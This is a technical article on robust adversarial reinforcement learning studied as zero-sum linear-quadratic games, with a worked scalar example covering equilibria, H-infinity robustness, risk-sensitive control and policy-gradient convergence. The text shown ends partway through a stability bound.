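# Convergence and stability of robust adversarial training in linear-quadratic games

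## Adversarial training as a linear-quadratic game

Robust adversarial training is a method in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. It trains two programs on one simulated system. The controller tries to do a task, such as keeping a robot upright, and the adversary disturbs the system to make the controller fail. A controller that has practised against a good adversary should cope better with accidental disturbances in the real world. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya introduced the idea in 2005, borrowing it from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance rather than the average one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its popular form and its usual abbreviation, RARL. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*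 (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a dominant paradigm for making learned controllers robust.

It is hard to tell whether the two programs will converge, and to what, when both are neural networks. It is much easier when the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, because the contest is then a zero-sum linear-quadratic (LQ) game, which control theorists know how to solve exactly. Zhang, Hu and Başar studied RARL in this setting in their 2020 paper *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and found that ordinary alternating training can make even a one-dimensional system unstable.

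### From the simulator to the adversary

Robots learn in simulators because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But every simulator differs from the real world in some way, and roboticists call this difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists its causes. Simulators treat a robot's links as rigid, though real links bend and vibrate under load. They use crude models of contact, so a gripper that holds an object in simulation may let it slip in reality. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the motors' torque. Even when the physics is right, the engineer may have entered the wrong mass or friction, and both can change as parts wear.

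Learning makes this worse, since a policy that maximises simulated reward will exploit the simulator's errors when doing so raises that reward. Feedback also makes it worse, because closed-loop operation amplifies any gap (*Physical AI*, 2026). Each action changes the state to which the next action responds, so a small early error can lead the robot into situations that its training did not cover.

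A perfect simulator is unattainable, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy doesn't need one if it can tolerate the differences between simulation and reality. The obvious way to build that tolerance is to vary properties such as friction and mass during training. Pinto and colleagues objected that no one can list everything that might differ, so they treated the differences as forces instead. For example, if a simulated walker learns on ice and must later walk on carpet, the added friction acts like an extra force at its feet, against the direction of motion. They hypothesized, but did not prove, that a walker able to withstand every such force could also handle the change of floor. In practice, there are far too many possible forces to sample.

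The adversary learns which forces do the most harm. Its reward is the negative of the controller's, which makes the game zero-sum. It has to keep learning because a controller trained against one fixed opponent can overfit to its behavior. The designer sets how much force the adversary may use. With no force allowed, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and with enough force the adversary can make the task impossible.

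Write K for the parameters of the controller's policy and L for those of the adversary's. The training loop is then:

```
start from some K and L
repeat
    repeat N_L times:              # K stays fixed
        run the system with both policies
        change L a little so that the controller does worse
    repeat N_K times:              # L stays fixed
        run the system with both policies
        change K a little so that the controller does better
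until K and L stop changing
```

Pinto and colleagues trained the controller first in each round, whereas Zhang and colleagues start with the adversary, as here. Over many rounds, this difference only shifts the loop by half a round. N_K and N_L matter more because they determine how far one player can get ahead while the other is held fixed, and the scheme gives no rule for choosing them. Nothing in the loop guarantees that the condition in its last line will be met, either. According to *Taming the Adversary*, a 2026 paper, a known problem with RARL is that the adversary can converge faster than the controller, which then faces disturbances too severe to learn from.

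### States, gains and stability

In the LQ version the system moves in discrete time steps according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + C w(t).

Here x is the state, a vector of the quantities that determine what happens next (for a robot, positions and velocities). The controller chooses u and the adversary chooses w. The matrix A describes how the state would evolve if both players did nothing, and B and C describe how u and w affect it.

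Both players respond to the current state through a fixed matrix, or gain: u = −Kx and w = −Lx. These two matrices are all that training adjusts. Substituting them gives

x(t+1) = (A − BK − CL) x(t),

so each step multiplies the state by the same closed-loop matrix. What happens in the long run depends on that matrix's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, the state shrinks to zero from any starting point and the closed loop is stable. If ρ exceeds 1, almost every starting state grows without bound.

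The pair (K, L) is stabilising when ρ(A − BK − CL) < 1. The controller's gain K is stabilising on its own when ρ(A − BK) < 1, that is, when it stabilises the system without an adversary. Neither property implies the other, because an adversary can destabilise a system that K stabilises alone, and a K that fails alone can form a stabilising pair with some L.

### The cost and the equilibrium

At every step the controller incurs the cost

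x'Qx + u'Ru u − w'Rw w,

where the prime denotes a transpose and Q, Ru and Rw are positive definite matrices. The first term charges for being away from zero and the second for control effort. The third has a minus sign because it is the adversary's bill. The adversary wants the total to be large, and any disturbance it applies counts against that total at a price Rw. Without such a price it would push without limit. (In RARL a cap on the force does this job. A price and a cap are not the same thing, although both keep the adversary finite.)

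The total cost J(K, L) is the sum of these stage costs over all time, averaged over a random initial state. The controller minimises J and the adversary maximises it. A best response is the gain that is optimal for one player while the other's stays fixed, if there is one. A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (K*, L*) in which each gain is a best response to the other:

J(K*, L) ≤ J(K*, L*) ≤ J(K, L*).

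Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) specify in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* that the inequalities compare the equilibrium only with stabilising pairs.

At equilibrium, neither player would do better with memory or a nonlinear rule than with linear feedback. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) restates the classical result that, whenever the finite-horizon game has a saddle point, the saddle-point policies are linear in the state. Bu and colleagues cite the counterpart for an infinite horizon, where the gains are also constant over time.

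*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026) states the usual conditions for the equilibrium to exist. Some linear feedback through the two inputs together must be able to stabilise the system. Any part of the state that does not die out by itself must affect the cost. The matrix Rw − C'P*C must also be positive definite, where P* is the matrix for which x'P*x is the equilibrium cost of starting from state x. This last condition means that the adversary's immediate penalty for a disturbance must exceed the later cost the disturbance causes. If the later cost exceeded the penalty, the adversary could always gain by making the disturbance larger, and no finite best disturbance would exist.

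The equilibrium controller K* is also robust to nonlinear opponents, because no disturbance sequence can raise the total above the equilibrium value while the controller plays K*. Zhang and colleagues use this to connect the game with the reality gap. When a linear system approximates a nonlinear one, the remaining error is a nonlinear function of the state. The guarantee covers this error if it is treated as w, at least for errors that enter through C. However, the total includes a penalty on the adversary's disturbance, so a large disturbance may still do large damage, up to a limit that grows with the penalty. Control theorists express such guarantees through the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a stable system can amplify the energy of a disturbance.

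### Why study so simple a game

If RARL performs poorly on a simulated walking robot, the network may have been too small, the gradient estimates may have been too noisy, or no better policy may exist. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) criticizes the popular locomotion benchmarks because nobody knows their optimal policies or highest achievable rewards, so the best published results may be far from optimal.

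The LQ game rules out these explanations for a training failure. The policy is a matrix, and the available matrices include the equilibrium policy, so the failure can't come from a network's inability to represent it. A formula gives the exact gradient, so training need not involve sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues call this the ideal case and deliberately look for failures there, since estimation error could only add to the instability. The equilibrium can be computed independently of training by solving a Riccati equation (a fixed-point equation for P*). If training ends somewhere else or diverges, the cause is therefore the update rule, its step sizes or its starting point. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) recommends LQ games as a benchmark for settings with several simultaneous learners,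 for similar reasons.

Linear-quadratic games are modeled on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which is the same problem without the adversary. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, used LQR to compare learning methods, reasoning that if a complicated method fails on a simple problem, the method probably has a flaw. Recht also defended the use of linear systems, since many machines behave almost linearly over their intended operating range, and engineers work hard to make them do so. The designer chooses the cost function, and a quadratic one is often good enough.

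That defence seems fair, but it justifies generalising from failures more than from successes. If the alternating loop fails with exact gradients and two parameters to learn, no general theorem can guarantee that it works. Another loop's success in the same setting is some evidence about nonlinear systems near an operating point, where the linear approximation holds, but little evidence about a large network controlling a robot that is falling over.

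### A system with one state

Zhang and colleagues use a system small enough to check by hand as their main example. Every matrix is a single number: A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736. Without control or disturbance, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step. A unit of control moves the state three times as far as a unit of disturbance, and the penalty per squared unit is roughly twice as large for disturbance as for control.

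With u = −Kx and w = −Lx, each step multiplies the state by

a = A − BK − CL = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L,

so that x(t) = aᵗ x(0). The spectral radius is just |a|. Without an adversary, K is stabilising when it lies between about −8.22 and −3.78. The stabilising pairs form a slanted strip in the (K, L) plane, between the lines a = 1 and a = −1.

At time t the stage cost is x(t)² + K²x(t)² − 2.0736L²x(t)², which equals (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) a²ᵗ x(0)². Only the factor a²ᵗ depends on time. When |a| < 1 the sum over all t is a geometric series, 1 + a² + a⁴ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − a²). Let the initial state have mean zero and variance s. Averaging over it gives

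J(K, L) = s(1 + K² − 2.0736L²)/(1 − a²).

To find the equilibrium without any training, let P x² be the equilibrium cost from state x. At each step the controller picks u to minimise u² + P(Ax + Bu + Cw)², and the adversary picks w to maximise −2.0736w² + P(Ax + Bu + Cw)². Setting the two derivatives to zero gives K = BPa and L = −CPa/2.0736. Put these into the definition of a and into the identity P = 1 + K² − 2.0736L² + a²P, and everything collapses into one quadratic equation:

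0.1916P² − 6.4816P − 1 = 0.

Its only positive root is P ≈ 33.97, which gives a ≈ 0.359 and the gains (K*, L*) = (−5.4957, 0.8834). The condition on the disturbance penalty holds, since 2.0736 − 0.0225 × 33.97 ≈ 1.31 is well above zero. The controller cuts the growth factor from 2.7 to 0.227, and the adversary raises it to 0.359.

The cost formula shows that neither player benefits from leaving the equilibrium on its own. At equilibrium, the cost J is 33.97s. If the adversary plays L = 0, J falls to 32.90s. If it doubles its gain, J falls to 32.63s, because the penalty on the extra disturbance exceeds the harm it does. If the controller moves to K = −5 or K = −6, J rises to 36.90s or 36.01s, respectively.

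If the controller sets K = 0 while the adversary keeps playing L*, the state grows by a factor of 2.83 per step. The stage cost is (1 − 1.618)x², which is negative because the penalty on the adversary's disturbance exceeds the cost of the state. The total cost therefore diverges to minus infinity, the best possible value for the controller, even though the state grows without bound. (The formula for J would give 0.088s, but it is invalid here because the geometric series no longer converges.) The qualification from Bu and colleagues rules out this case. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) excludes it by assuming instead that Q − L*'Rw L* is positive definite. In the scalar system that quantity is −0.618, so the assumption fails even though the equilibrium exists.

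## What the equilibrium controller guarantees

Under K*, the total cost never exceeds the equilibrium value x(0)'P*x(0), whatever the disturbance. Moving the adversary's penalty to the other side gives a bound on the costs of state and control alone:

Σ (x'Qx + u'Ru u) ≤ x(0)'P*x(0) + Σ w'Rw w.

In the scalar system, these costs total at most 33.97x(0)² plus 2.0736 times the energy of the disturbance (the sum of its squares over time). The H-infinity norm reduces a bound of this kind to a single number that can be used to compare K* with other controllers.

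### The largest amplification

Fix a stabilising K and start the system at x(0) = 0, so that only the disturbance can move it. Call Σ(x'Qx + u'Ru u) the output energy. The H-infinity norm of the closed loop is the worst ratio of output to disturbance, over all disturbances of finite energy:

‖T(K)‖∞ = sup √( Σ(x'Qx + u'Ru u) / Σ w'w ).

There is also a formula that needs no search over disturbances. A stable linear system responds to a sinusoid with a sinusoid of the same frequency, and it amplifies a mixture of frequencies no more than the worst frequency in the mixture. It is therefore enough to check each frequency θ, as in the definition that Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, use. In the notation of the LQ game it reads

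‖T(K)‖∞ = sup over θ of σmax[ (Q + K'Ru K)^½ (e^{iθ}I − A + BK)⁻¹ C ],

where σmax is the largest singular value.

In the scalar system, the growth factor without an adversary is 2.7 + 0.45K. If it is positive, the worst disturbance is a long steady push. If it is negative, the worst disturbance alternates in sign. Either way, a push of constant size |w| eventually holds the state at size 0.15|w|/(1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|), and the output is √(1 + K²) times as large as the state. Hence

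‖T(K)‖∞ = 0.15√(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|).

For K* = −5.4957 this norm is about 1.08. In the game, the adversary's penalty for a disturbance w is w'Rw w, so it is convenient to measure the disturbance's energy by that quantity. In the scalar case, this weighting divides the norm by √Rw = 1.44, which gives 0.75. A stabilising K whose weighted norm is below 1 is robustly stabilising.

### From a finite worst case to a bound

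Suppose that Rw = γ²I and that, against some stabilising K, the adversary can achieve only a finite total. From x(0) = 0, the total for a given disturbance is

output energy − γ² × disturbance energy.

Because the system is linear and starts at zero, doubling the disturbance doubles the state and control at every step. Both energies quadruple, and so does the total. If any disturbance gave a positive total, the adversary could keep doubling it and the total would grow without limit, contrary to the assumption. So every disturbance gives a total of zero or less. The output energy is then at most γ² times the disturbance energy, and taking square roots shows that the system amplifies no disturbance by more than γ.

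The converse requires the norm to be strictly below γ. The penalty on a sufficiently large disturbance then always exceeds the adversary's gain from it, so the worst case is finite from any starting state. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) restates the resulting classical theorem, equating the feasibility of attenuation level γ with a finite value for the corresponding game.

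This is why solving a game against an imaginary opponent also solves a problem in robust control. According to *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control*, control theorists originally posed that problem in the frequency domain, which made it hard to solve. Glover and Doyle developed solutions in the time domain, and Başar then recast the problem as a dynamic game that can be solved backwards in time.

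### The Riccati equation of the game

To solve the game backwards, suppose that the cost from the next state onwards is x'Px. Let y = Ax + Bu be the state the system would reach without a disturbance. The adversary then chooses w to maximise

−w'Rw w + (y + Cw)'P(y + Cw).

The quadratic part in w is −w'(Rw − C'PC)w. If Rw − C'PC is positive definite, there is a single best disturbance, and substituting it gives y'P̃y, where

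P̃ = P + PC(Rw − C'PC)⁻¹C'P.

The adversary in effect raises the cost matrix for future states from P to P̃, and the controller then solves an ordinary LQR step with P̃. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, also solve for the adversary first and then the controller in their proof, with random noise added and a disturbance that can push the state in any direction.

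At equilibrium, P must reproduce itself from one step to the next. This gives the game Riccati equation

P* = Q + A'P*Λ⁻¹A, with Λ = I + (B Ru⁻¹B' − C Rw⁻¹C')P*,

and the two gains

K* = Ru⁻¹B'P*Λ⁻¹A and L* = −Rw⁻¹C'P*Λ⁻¹A.

The relevant solution P* is the smallest positive definite one, and Rw − C'P*C must also be positive definite. The matrix Λ⁻¹A is the closed loop with both players at equilibrium. Without the adversary's term, C Rw⁻¹C', the equation is that of LQR. In the equation, this term acts as a loss of control authority. In the scalar system, it reduces the control coefficient from 0.2025 to 0.1916.

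Cai and Cao (2023), in *On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness*, note that the steady policies from this equation usually achieve only the upper value of the game, the cost that the controller can guarantee not to exceed. The adversary cannot guarantee the same amount by playing L*, as the example with K = 0 showed. This hardly matters for robustness, since only K* goes into the real machine.

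### When disturbance is too cheap

In the scalar system, the gain K = −6 cancels the state, because 2.7 − 0.45 × 6 = 0. A single disturbance w then moves the state to 0.15w, the next stage cost is (1 + 36)(0.15w)² = 0.8325w², and the state returns to zero. The adversary's penalty for this disturbance is Rw w². If Rw is below 0.8325, the adversary makes a net gain from any nonzero disturbance, and doubling the disturbance quadruples that gain.

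The norm is smallest at K = −6, where it equals 0.15√37 ≈ 0.912. If K moves from there towards zero, part of the state carries over to the next step and steady pushes accumulate, while if K moves the other way, the state overshoots and alternating pushes accumulate. The square of the minimum norm is the threshold, 0.8325, below which no controller has a finite worst case.

The Riccati equation gives the same threshold. As Rw falls from 2.0736 to 0.8325, P* rises from 33.97 to 37, at which point 0.0225P* equals Rw. The adversary multiplies the weight on future states by P̃/P, which is 1.58 at Rw = 2.0736 and tends to infinity at the threshold. The penalty on control effort becomes negligible by comparison, so K* tends to −6.

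Below the threshold, the equation can still have a solution that looks reasonable. With Rw = 0.7, its positive root is about 38.08 and the gains are about (−6.18, 2.94), which together shrink the state to 0.36 of its size at each step. But 0.0225 × 38.08 is 0.857, which exceeds 0.7, so the expression the adversary should maximise curves upwards. The adversary's formula therefore gives the least harmful disturbance at each step instead of the most harmful. A program that solves the equation without checking the condition would report an equilibrium that does not exist.

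*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* gives the finite-horizon version for matrices. If Rw − C'P*C has even one negative eigenvalue at any step, the penalty on disturbance is too small in the corresponding direction, so the upper value is infinite and no state-feedback controller achieves attenuation γ.

### Which model errors the guarantee covers

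Unlike an outside force, a model error depends on what the system does. We can represent it as a map from the closed loop's output (the weighted state and control) to a disturbance w that enters through C. The danger is that the error moves the state, which in turn makes the error larger.

The small-gain theorem states when this cannot get out of hand. Write g for the norm of the closed loop and ‖·‖ for the square root of a signal's energy. Suppose the error is never larger than δ times the output, so ‖w‖ ≤ δ‖z‖, where z is the output. The closed loop in turn satisfies ‖z‖ ≤ c + g‖w‖, where c depends on the starting state. Together,

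‖z‖ ≤ c + gδ‖z‖, and therefore ‖z‖ ≤ c/(1 − gδ) if gδ < 1.

The output has finite energy, so the state must decay to zero. (A careful proof first applies the inequalities up to a finite time, to avoid assuming that the energies are finite.) Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for stable linear errors, but the proof relies only on the size of the error. The error may therefore be nonlinear, change over time and have memory, as long as it does not depend on the future.

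For K* in the scalar system, g is 1.08, so δ can be as large as 0.92. This means the real next state may differ from the predicted one by up to about 0.77|x|. As a direct check, the controller leaves 0.227 of the state, and 0.227 + 0.77 is below 1. The true growth factor could be 3.4 instead of 2.7, or the control could be 30% weaker than the model assumes, but not both at once.

The guarantee does not cover errors outside this class. If C lets the disturbance act only on a robot's base, the norm gives no information about an error in the modelled friction of its elbow. An error that enters in the right place can also be too large. Suppose the control in the scalar system arrives one step late. The state then follows x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 2.473x(t−1), and its oscillations grow by a factor of 1.57 per step. No constant gain stabilises this system with such a delay, so the problem is not specific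 to K*, but an engineer who knew only that the norm was 0.75 would have had no warning of the instability.

Engineers therefore have reason to be wary of the best attainable attenuation. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* notes that the controller that achieves it may be too sensitive to modelling errors for practical use, and recommends a γ somewhat above the minimum. This controller is the most robust only to the kind of errors that the norm measures. With the delayed control, K = −6 makes the oscillations grow faster than K* does, by 1.64 per step.

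### The same gain from random noise

The equilibrium controller also solves a problem that has no adversary. Replace the disturbance with Gaussian noise, and let the controller minimise

(2/β) log E exp[(β/2) × total cost],

averaged over time, where β > 0. The exponential gives extra weight to rare, expensive runs. For small β the criterion is approximately the mean cost plus β/4 times its variance, so a larger β means more aversion to risk. Control theorists call this risk-sensitive control.

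Let the noise be Cw, where each w is an independent standard Gaussian vector. The probability density of a noise sequence is proportional to exp(−½Σw'w). Multiplying this by the exponential of the cost gives

exp{ (β/2) [ total cost − (1/β) Σw'w ] }.

The bracket is the game's payoff with γ² = 1/β. At each step of the backward solution, the logarithm of the Gaussian integral equals the maximum of the exponent plus a term that does not depend on the control. Averaging over the noise therefore gives the same u as letting an adversary pick the worst w, so the optimal gains are the same, although the optimal costs generally differ.

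The scalar game corresponds to β = 1/2.0736 ≈ 0.48. The game's threshold corresponds to β = 1/0.8325 ≈ 1.2, above which the expected exponential cost is infinite for every controller. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit H-infinity constraint, because the risk-sensitive cost is finite only for stabilising gains whose norm is below 1/√β. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) extends the equivalence to controllers that add random noise to their actions. In the corresponding game, the adversary disturbs the control input as well as the state.

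### What robustness costs in ordinary conditions

A controller built for the worst disturbance will usually do worse than LQR when the disturbance is only random noise. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, measure the loss with an exact formula. If K₀ is the LQR gain and P₀ the solution of its Riccati equation, the extra average cost per step of using K is

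Tr[ Σ(K) (K − K₀)'(Ru + B'P₀B)(K − K₀) ],

where Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state. The loss is roughly quadratic in the distance from K₀, so the first small step towards robustness is almost free.

For the scalar system with noise of variance s in the state at every step, the figures are:

| Controller | K | H-infinity norm | Tolerated error in next state | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
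| LQR | −5.20 | 1.24 | 0.64\|x\| | 32.2s |
| Equilibrium, Rw = 2.0736 | −5.50 | 1.08 | 0.77\|x\| | 32.9s |
| Lowest norm | −6.00 | 0.91 | 1.00\|x\| | 37.0s |

The equilibrium controller has a cost about 2% higher than LQR's and lowers the norm by 13%. Reducing the norm to its minimum raises the extra cost to 15%.

LQR achieves an attenuation of 1.24 here, so it meets the limit of 1.44 at a lower nominal cost than K*. If that limit were the only requirement, there would be no reason to use another controller. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) describes mixed control, which poses the problem this way, with one criterion for nominal performance and another for robustness. However, many versions minimise an upper bound on the nominal cost instead of the cost itself, and one common bound gives K* again. *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (2024) instead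 lets the distribution of the noise vary within a chosen radius. A radius of zero gives LQR when the nominal noise is uncorrelated over time, and the controller approaches the H-infinity one as the radius grows.

Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra cost that both shrink as γ⁻⁴ when γ is large. The scalar system already follows this rate closely, since doubling γ from 1.44 to 2.88 reduces the extra cost from 0.68s to 0.042s, a factor of about 16. The upper bound is larger when the control has little influence over some direction of the state, and the lower bound is larger when disturbances can easily move the closed loop under LQR. Robustness therefore adds more cost in the systems that most need it.

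In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues tested four controllers on a linearised model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight: LQR, an H-infinity controller, a mixed one, and an adversarially robust one designed for noise plus an adversary of limited average power. LQR did best under pure Gaussian noise, with the adversarially robust controller close behind. The adversarially robust controller did best when the mean of the noise drifted slowly and under the worst-case attack. Its win under attack was certain in advance, because they had optimised it for an attack of exactly that power. The result with drifting noise is better evidence, since they had not designed the controller for it, but it covers only one disturbance on one aircraft model.

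These comparisons all use a fixed linear gain. When disturbances are bounded and the horizon is finite, the best controller may change with the state. *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings) finds that the linear H-infinity controller is optimal only for initial states in a region around zero. Outside that region, the optimal controller is nonlinear, and it approaches LQR for large initial states. This is plausibly because a bounded disturbance matters little when the state is far from zero, so preparing for it helps less.

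## Stationary points and equilibria

Solving the Riccati equation gives the equilibrium directly but requires knowing A, B and C. RARL instead changes K and L in small steps along the gradient of the cost. It can converge only to a stationary point, a pair (K, L) at which the gradients with respect to both gains are zero. In most games, the gradients can also vanish at pairs that are not equilibria. In their 2019 paper on Nash equilibria, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, every stationary point of the LQ game is an equilibrium.

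### The two policy gradients

Fix a stabilising pair and write M = A − BK − CL for its closed-loop matrix. Let x'Px be the total cost from state x. This total is the cost of the current step plus the total from the next state, Mx, so P must satisfy

P = Q + K'Ru K − L'Rw L + M'PM.

This is a Lyapunov equation, which is linear in P and has exactly one solution when ρ(M) < 1. Averaging over the initial state gives J(K, L) = E[x(0)'Px(0)]. In the scalar system, this expression matches the earlier formula for J.

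Now let the controller change K by a small amount D. In state x, its action changes by −Dx. This changes the cost of control effort by about 2x'D'Ru Kx. It also moves the next state by −BDx, which changes all later costs by about −2x'D'B'PMx. The same two effects occur at every step, and adding them up over time gives the first of the two gradients:

∇K J = 2(Ru K − B'PM) Σ

∇L J = −2(Rw L + C'PM) Σ

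Here Σ = E[x(0)x(0)' + x(1)x(1)' + …] is the state correlation matrix, which measures how far the state moves from the origin in each direction. The bracket in the first line compares the extra effort a larger gain requires with the later cost it saves. The bracket in the second line compares the extra penalty the adversary incurs by using a larger gain with the extra damage the adversary causes.

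### Three ways to take a step

The plain method subtracts η∇K J from K and adds η∇L J to L, where η is the step size. The natural policy gradient first multiplies each gradient by Σ⁻¹, which leaves only the brackets:

K ← K − 2η(Ru K − B'PM) and L ← L − 2η(Rw L + C'PM).

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) explains where Σ⁻¹ comes from. If the controller adds Gaussian noise to its actions, Σ determines how much a change in K changes the distribution of those actions. The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much this distribution changes, rather than by how much the entries of K change.

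The Gauss-Newton update also divides by the curvature of the one-step problem. For the controller, it multiplies the bracket by (Ru + B'PB)⁻¹. For the adversary the corresponding matrix is (Rw − C'PC)⁻¹, which makes sense only if Rw − C'PC is positive definite. With η = ½, the controller's update becomes

K ← (Ru + B'PB)⁻¹B'P(A − CL).

This is the best action for the current step if both players go back to their old gains afterwards. Fazel and colleagues identify it with policy iteration, a much older method.

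The table gives the direction of each update, before multiplication by η, in the scalar system with s = 1 and no adversary (L = 0). In this case, the best gain is the LQR gain of −5.20.

| Update | What it needs to know | Direction at K = −4 | Direction at K = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∇K J | 339 | 4.02 |
| Natural gradient | ∇K J and Σ | 64.5 | 3.20 |
| Gauss-Newton | ∇K J, Σ and Ru + B'PB | 3.37 | 0.42 |

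At K = −4 the growth factor is 0.9, so the state decays slowly and both P and Σ are large. The plain gradient, which contains both, is 84 times as large at K = −4 as at K = −5. The Gauss-Newton direction is only eight times as large. A Gauss-Newton step with η = ½ moves K from −4 to −5.69, and from −5 to −5.21.

The better-scaled updates need more information. A learner without a model can estimate the gradient by perturbing K and comparing costs, and it can estimate Σ from the states it records. Zhang and colleagues consider the Gauss-Newton update impossible to estimate by sampling and leave it out of their model-free algorithms. All three updates have the same stationary points because the extra factors are invertible matrices.

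### A cost that is neither convex nor concave

Gradient methods are easiest to analyse when the cost is convex for the player who minimises it and concave for the player who maximises it. The LQ game has neither property in general.

The cost is not convex in the controller's gain. Zhang and colleagues show this with a three-state counterexample from Fazel and colleagues, in which A and B are identity matrices. Under one gain, K₁, the third state feeds the first with a factor of 10, the first feeds the second, and the second feeds nothing, so any disturbance disappears within three steps. The other gain, K₂, swaps the roles of the second and third states, so it also brings the system to rest. Under the average of the two gains, the first state feeds both of the others with a factor of ½, and each of them feeds it back with a factor of 5. These connections form loops, and the state can grow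 by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24 per step. The cost is therefore finite at K₁ and K₂ but infinite halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

The scalar system shows that J need not be concave in L. With K = −4 and s = 1, J is 89.5 at L = 0, 157 at L = 0.3 and 817 at L = 0.6. If J were concave, it would be at least 453 at L = 0.3, the average of the other two values. J curves upwards here because the adversary is pushing the growth factor towards 1.

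The three-state example also shows that the set of stabilising pairs is not convex, since (K₁, 0) and (K₂, 0) belong to it but their midpoint does not. However, Bu and colleagues prove in their paper on LQ games that the set is connected. If it consisted of separate pieces, small steps from a random start might never reach the piece that contains the equilibrium.

The set of stabilising gains (K, L) is connected. To see why, we can stack K and L into one gain G, as if a single player controlled both inputs, with input matrix H = [B C]. The closed loop A − HG is stable exactly when some positive definite X makes X − (A − HG)X(A − HG)' positive definite. In terms of X and Y = GX, this condition is a linear matrix inequality, so its solutions form a convex set. Any two stabilising gains correspond to two points in that set, and the line segment between them maps through G = YX⁻¹ to a continuous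 curve of stabilising gains.

### Why a stationary point is the equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues assume that the equilibrium (K*, L*) exists and that Rw − C'P*C is positive definite. They prove that a stabilising pair (K, L) is this equilibrium if both gradients vanish there, Σ has full rank, P is positive definite and −Rw + C'PC is invertible.

The proof turns the two gradient equations into the Riccati equation. Since Σ is invertible, both brackets must be zero:

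K = Ru⁻¹B'PM and L = −Rw⁻¹C'PM.

These expressions for K and L have the same form as the equilibrium gains, but M still depends on K and L. Substituting them into M = A − BK − CL gives ΛM = A, where Λ is the matrix from the game Riccati equation with P in place of P*. Zhang and colleagues use the invertibility of −Rw + C'PC to solve for K and L in terms of P alone. Substituting these gains into the Lyapunov equation gives the game Riccati equation, so P solves the same equation as P*.

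That equation can have several solutions, and the last step is to rule out the others. Bu and colleagues have a neat argument for this. If P and P* are both solutions, with closed loops M and M*, subtracting one equation from the other gives

P* − P = M*'(P* − P)M.

Applying this identity n times puts n factors of M*' on the left and n factors of M on the right. Both closed loops are stable, so the right-hand side converges to zero as n grows, and P must equal P*. The gains are then equal too. This argument does not require P to be positive definite. It also does not need the additional assumption of Zhang and colleagues that Q − L*'Rw L* is positive definite, which fails in the scalar system.

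Without the conditions, the formulas can give a false stationary point. In the scalar system, the quadratic equation for P has a second root at about −0.154, with gains of about (0.19, −0.03). Both brackets are zero at these gains, but the state grows by a factor of 2.78 per step, so J is not finite and has no gradient. A program that evaluated the formulas without checking stability would wrongly report that training had finished.

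The rank condition concerns the initial state. If s = 0, the scalar system always starts at rest, so J is zero for every stabilising pair and all such pairs are stationary. With several state variables, the same problem can arise in a direction in which the state is always zero. Drawing x(0) from a distribution with a full-rank covariance prevents this, because Σ is at least as large as E[x(0)x(0)'].

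The assumption that an equilibrium exists is easy to overlook. The false solution for Rw = 0.7, at (−6.18, 2.94), meets all the other conditions, and both gradients vanish there. But the adversary is at a local minimum of the cost it is meant to maximise. Switching to L = 0 would raise J from 38.08s to 39.44s. Gradient ascent would move away from such a point after the slightest disturbance.

### The barrier around a single player

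The single-player problem, LQR, is also nonconvex, but gradient descent solves it. For positive definite Ru and a full-rank initial covariance, Fazel and colleagues prove a property called gradient dominance:

J(K) − J(K₀) ≤ λ‖∇J(K)‖²,

where K₀ is the LQR gain and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. A gain with a small gradient must therefore have a nearly optimal cost, so descent cannot get stuck on a plateau or at a poor local minimum.

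This would be of little use if a step could leave the stabilising set, where J is infinite and has no gradient. Bu, Mesbahi and colleagues (2019), in *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods*, prove that the cost itself forms a barrier. Their argument yields the bound

J(K) ≥ λmin(E[x(0)x(0)']) λmin(Q) / (1 − ρ(A − BK)²),

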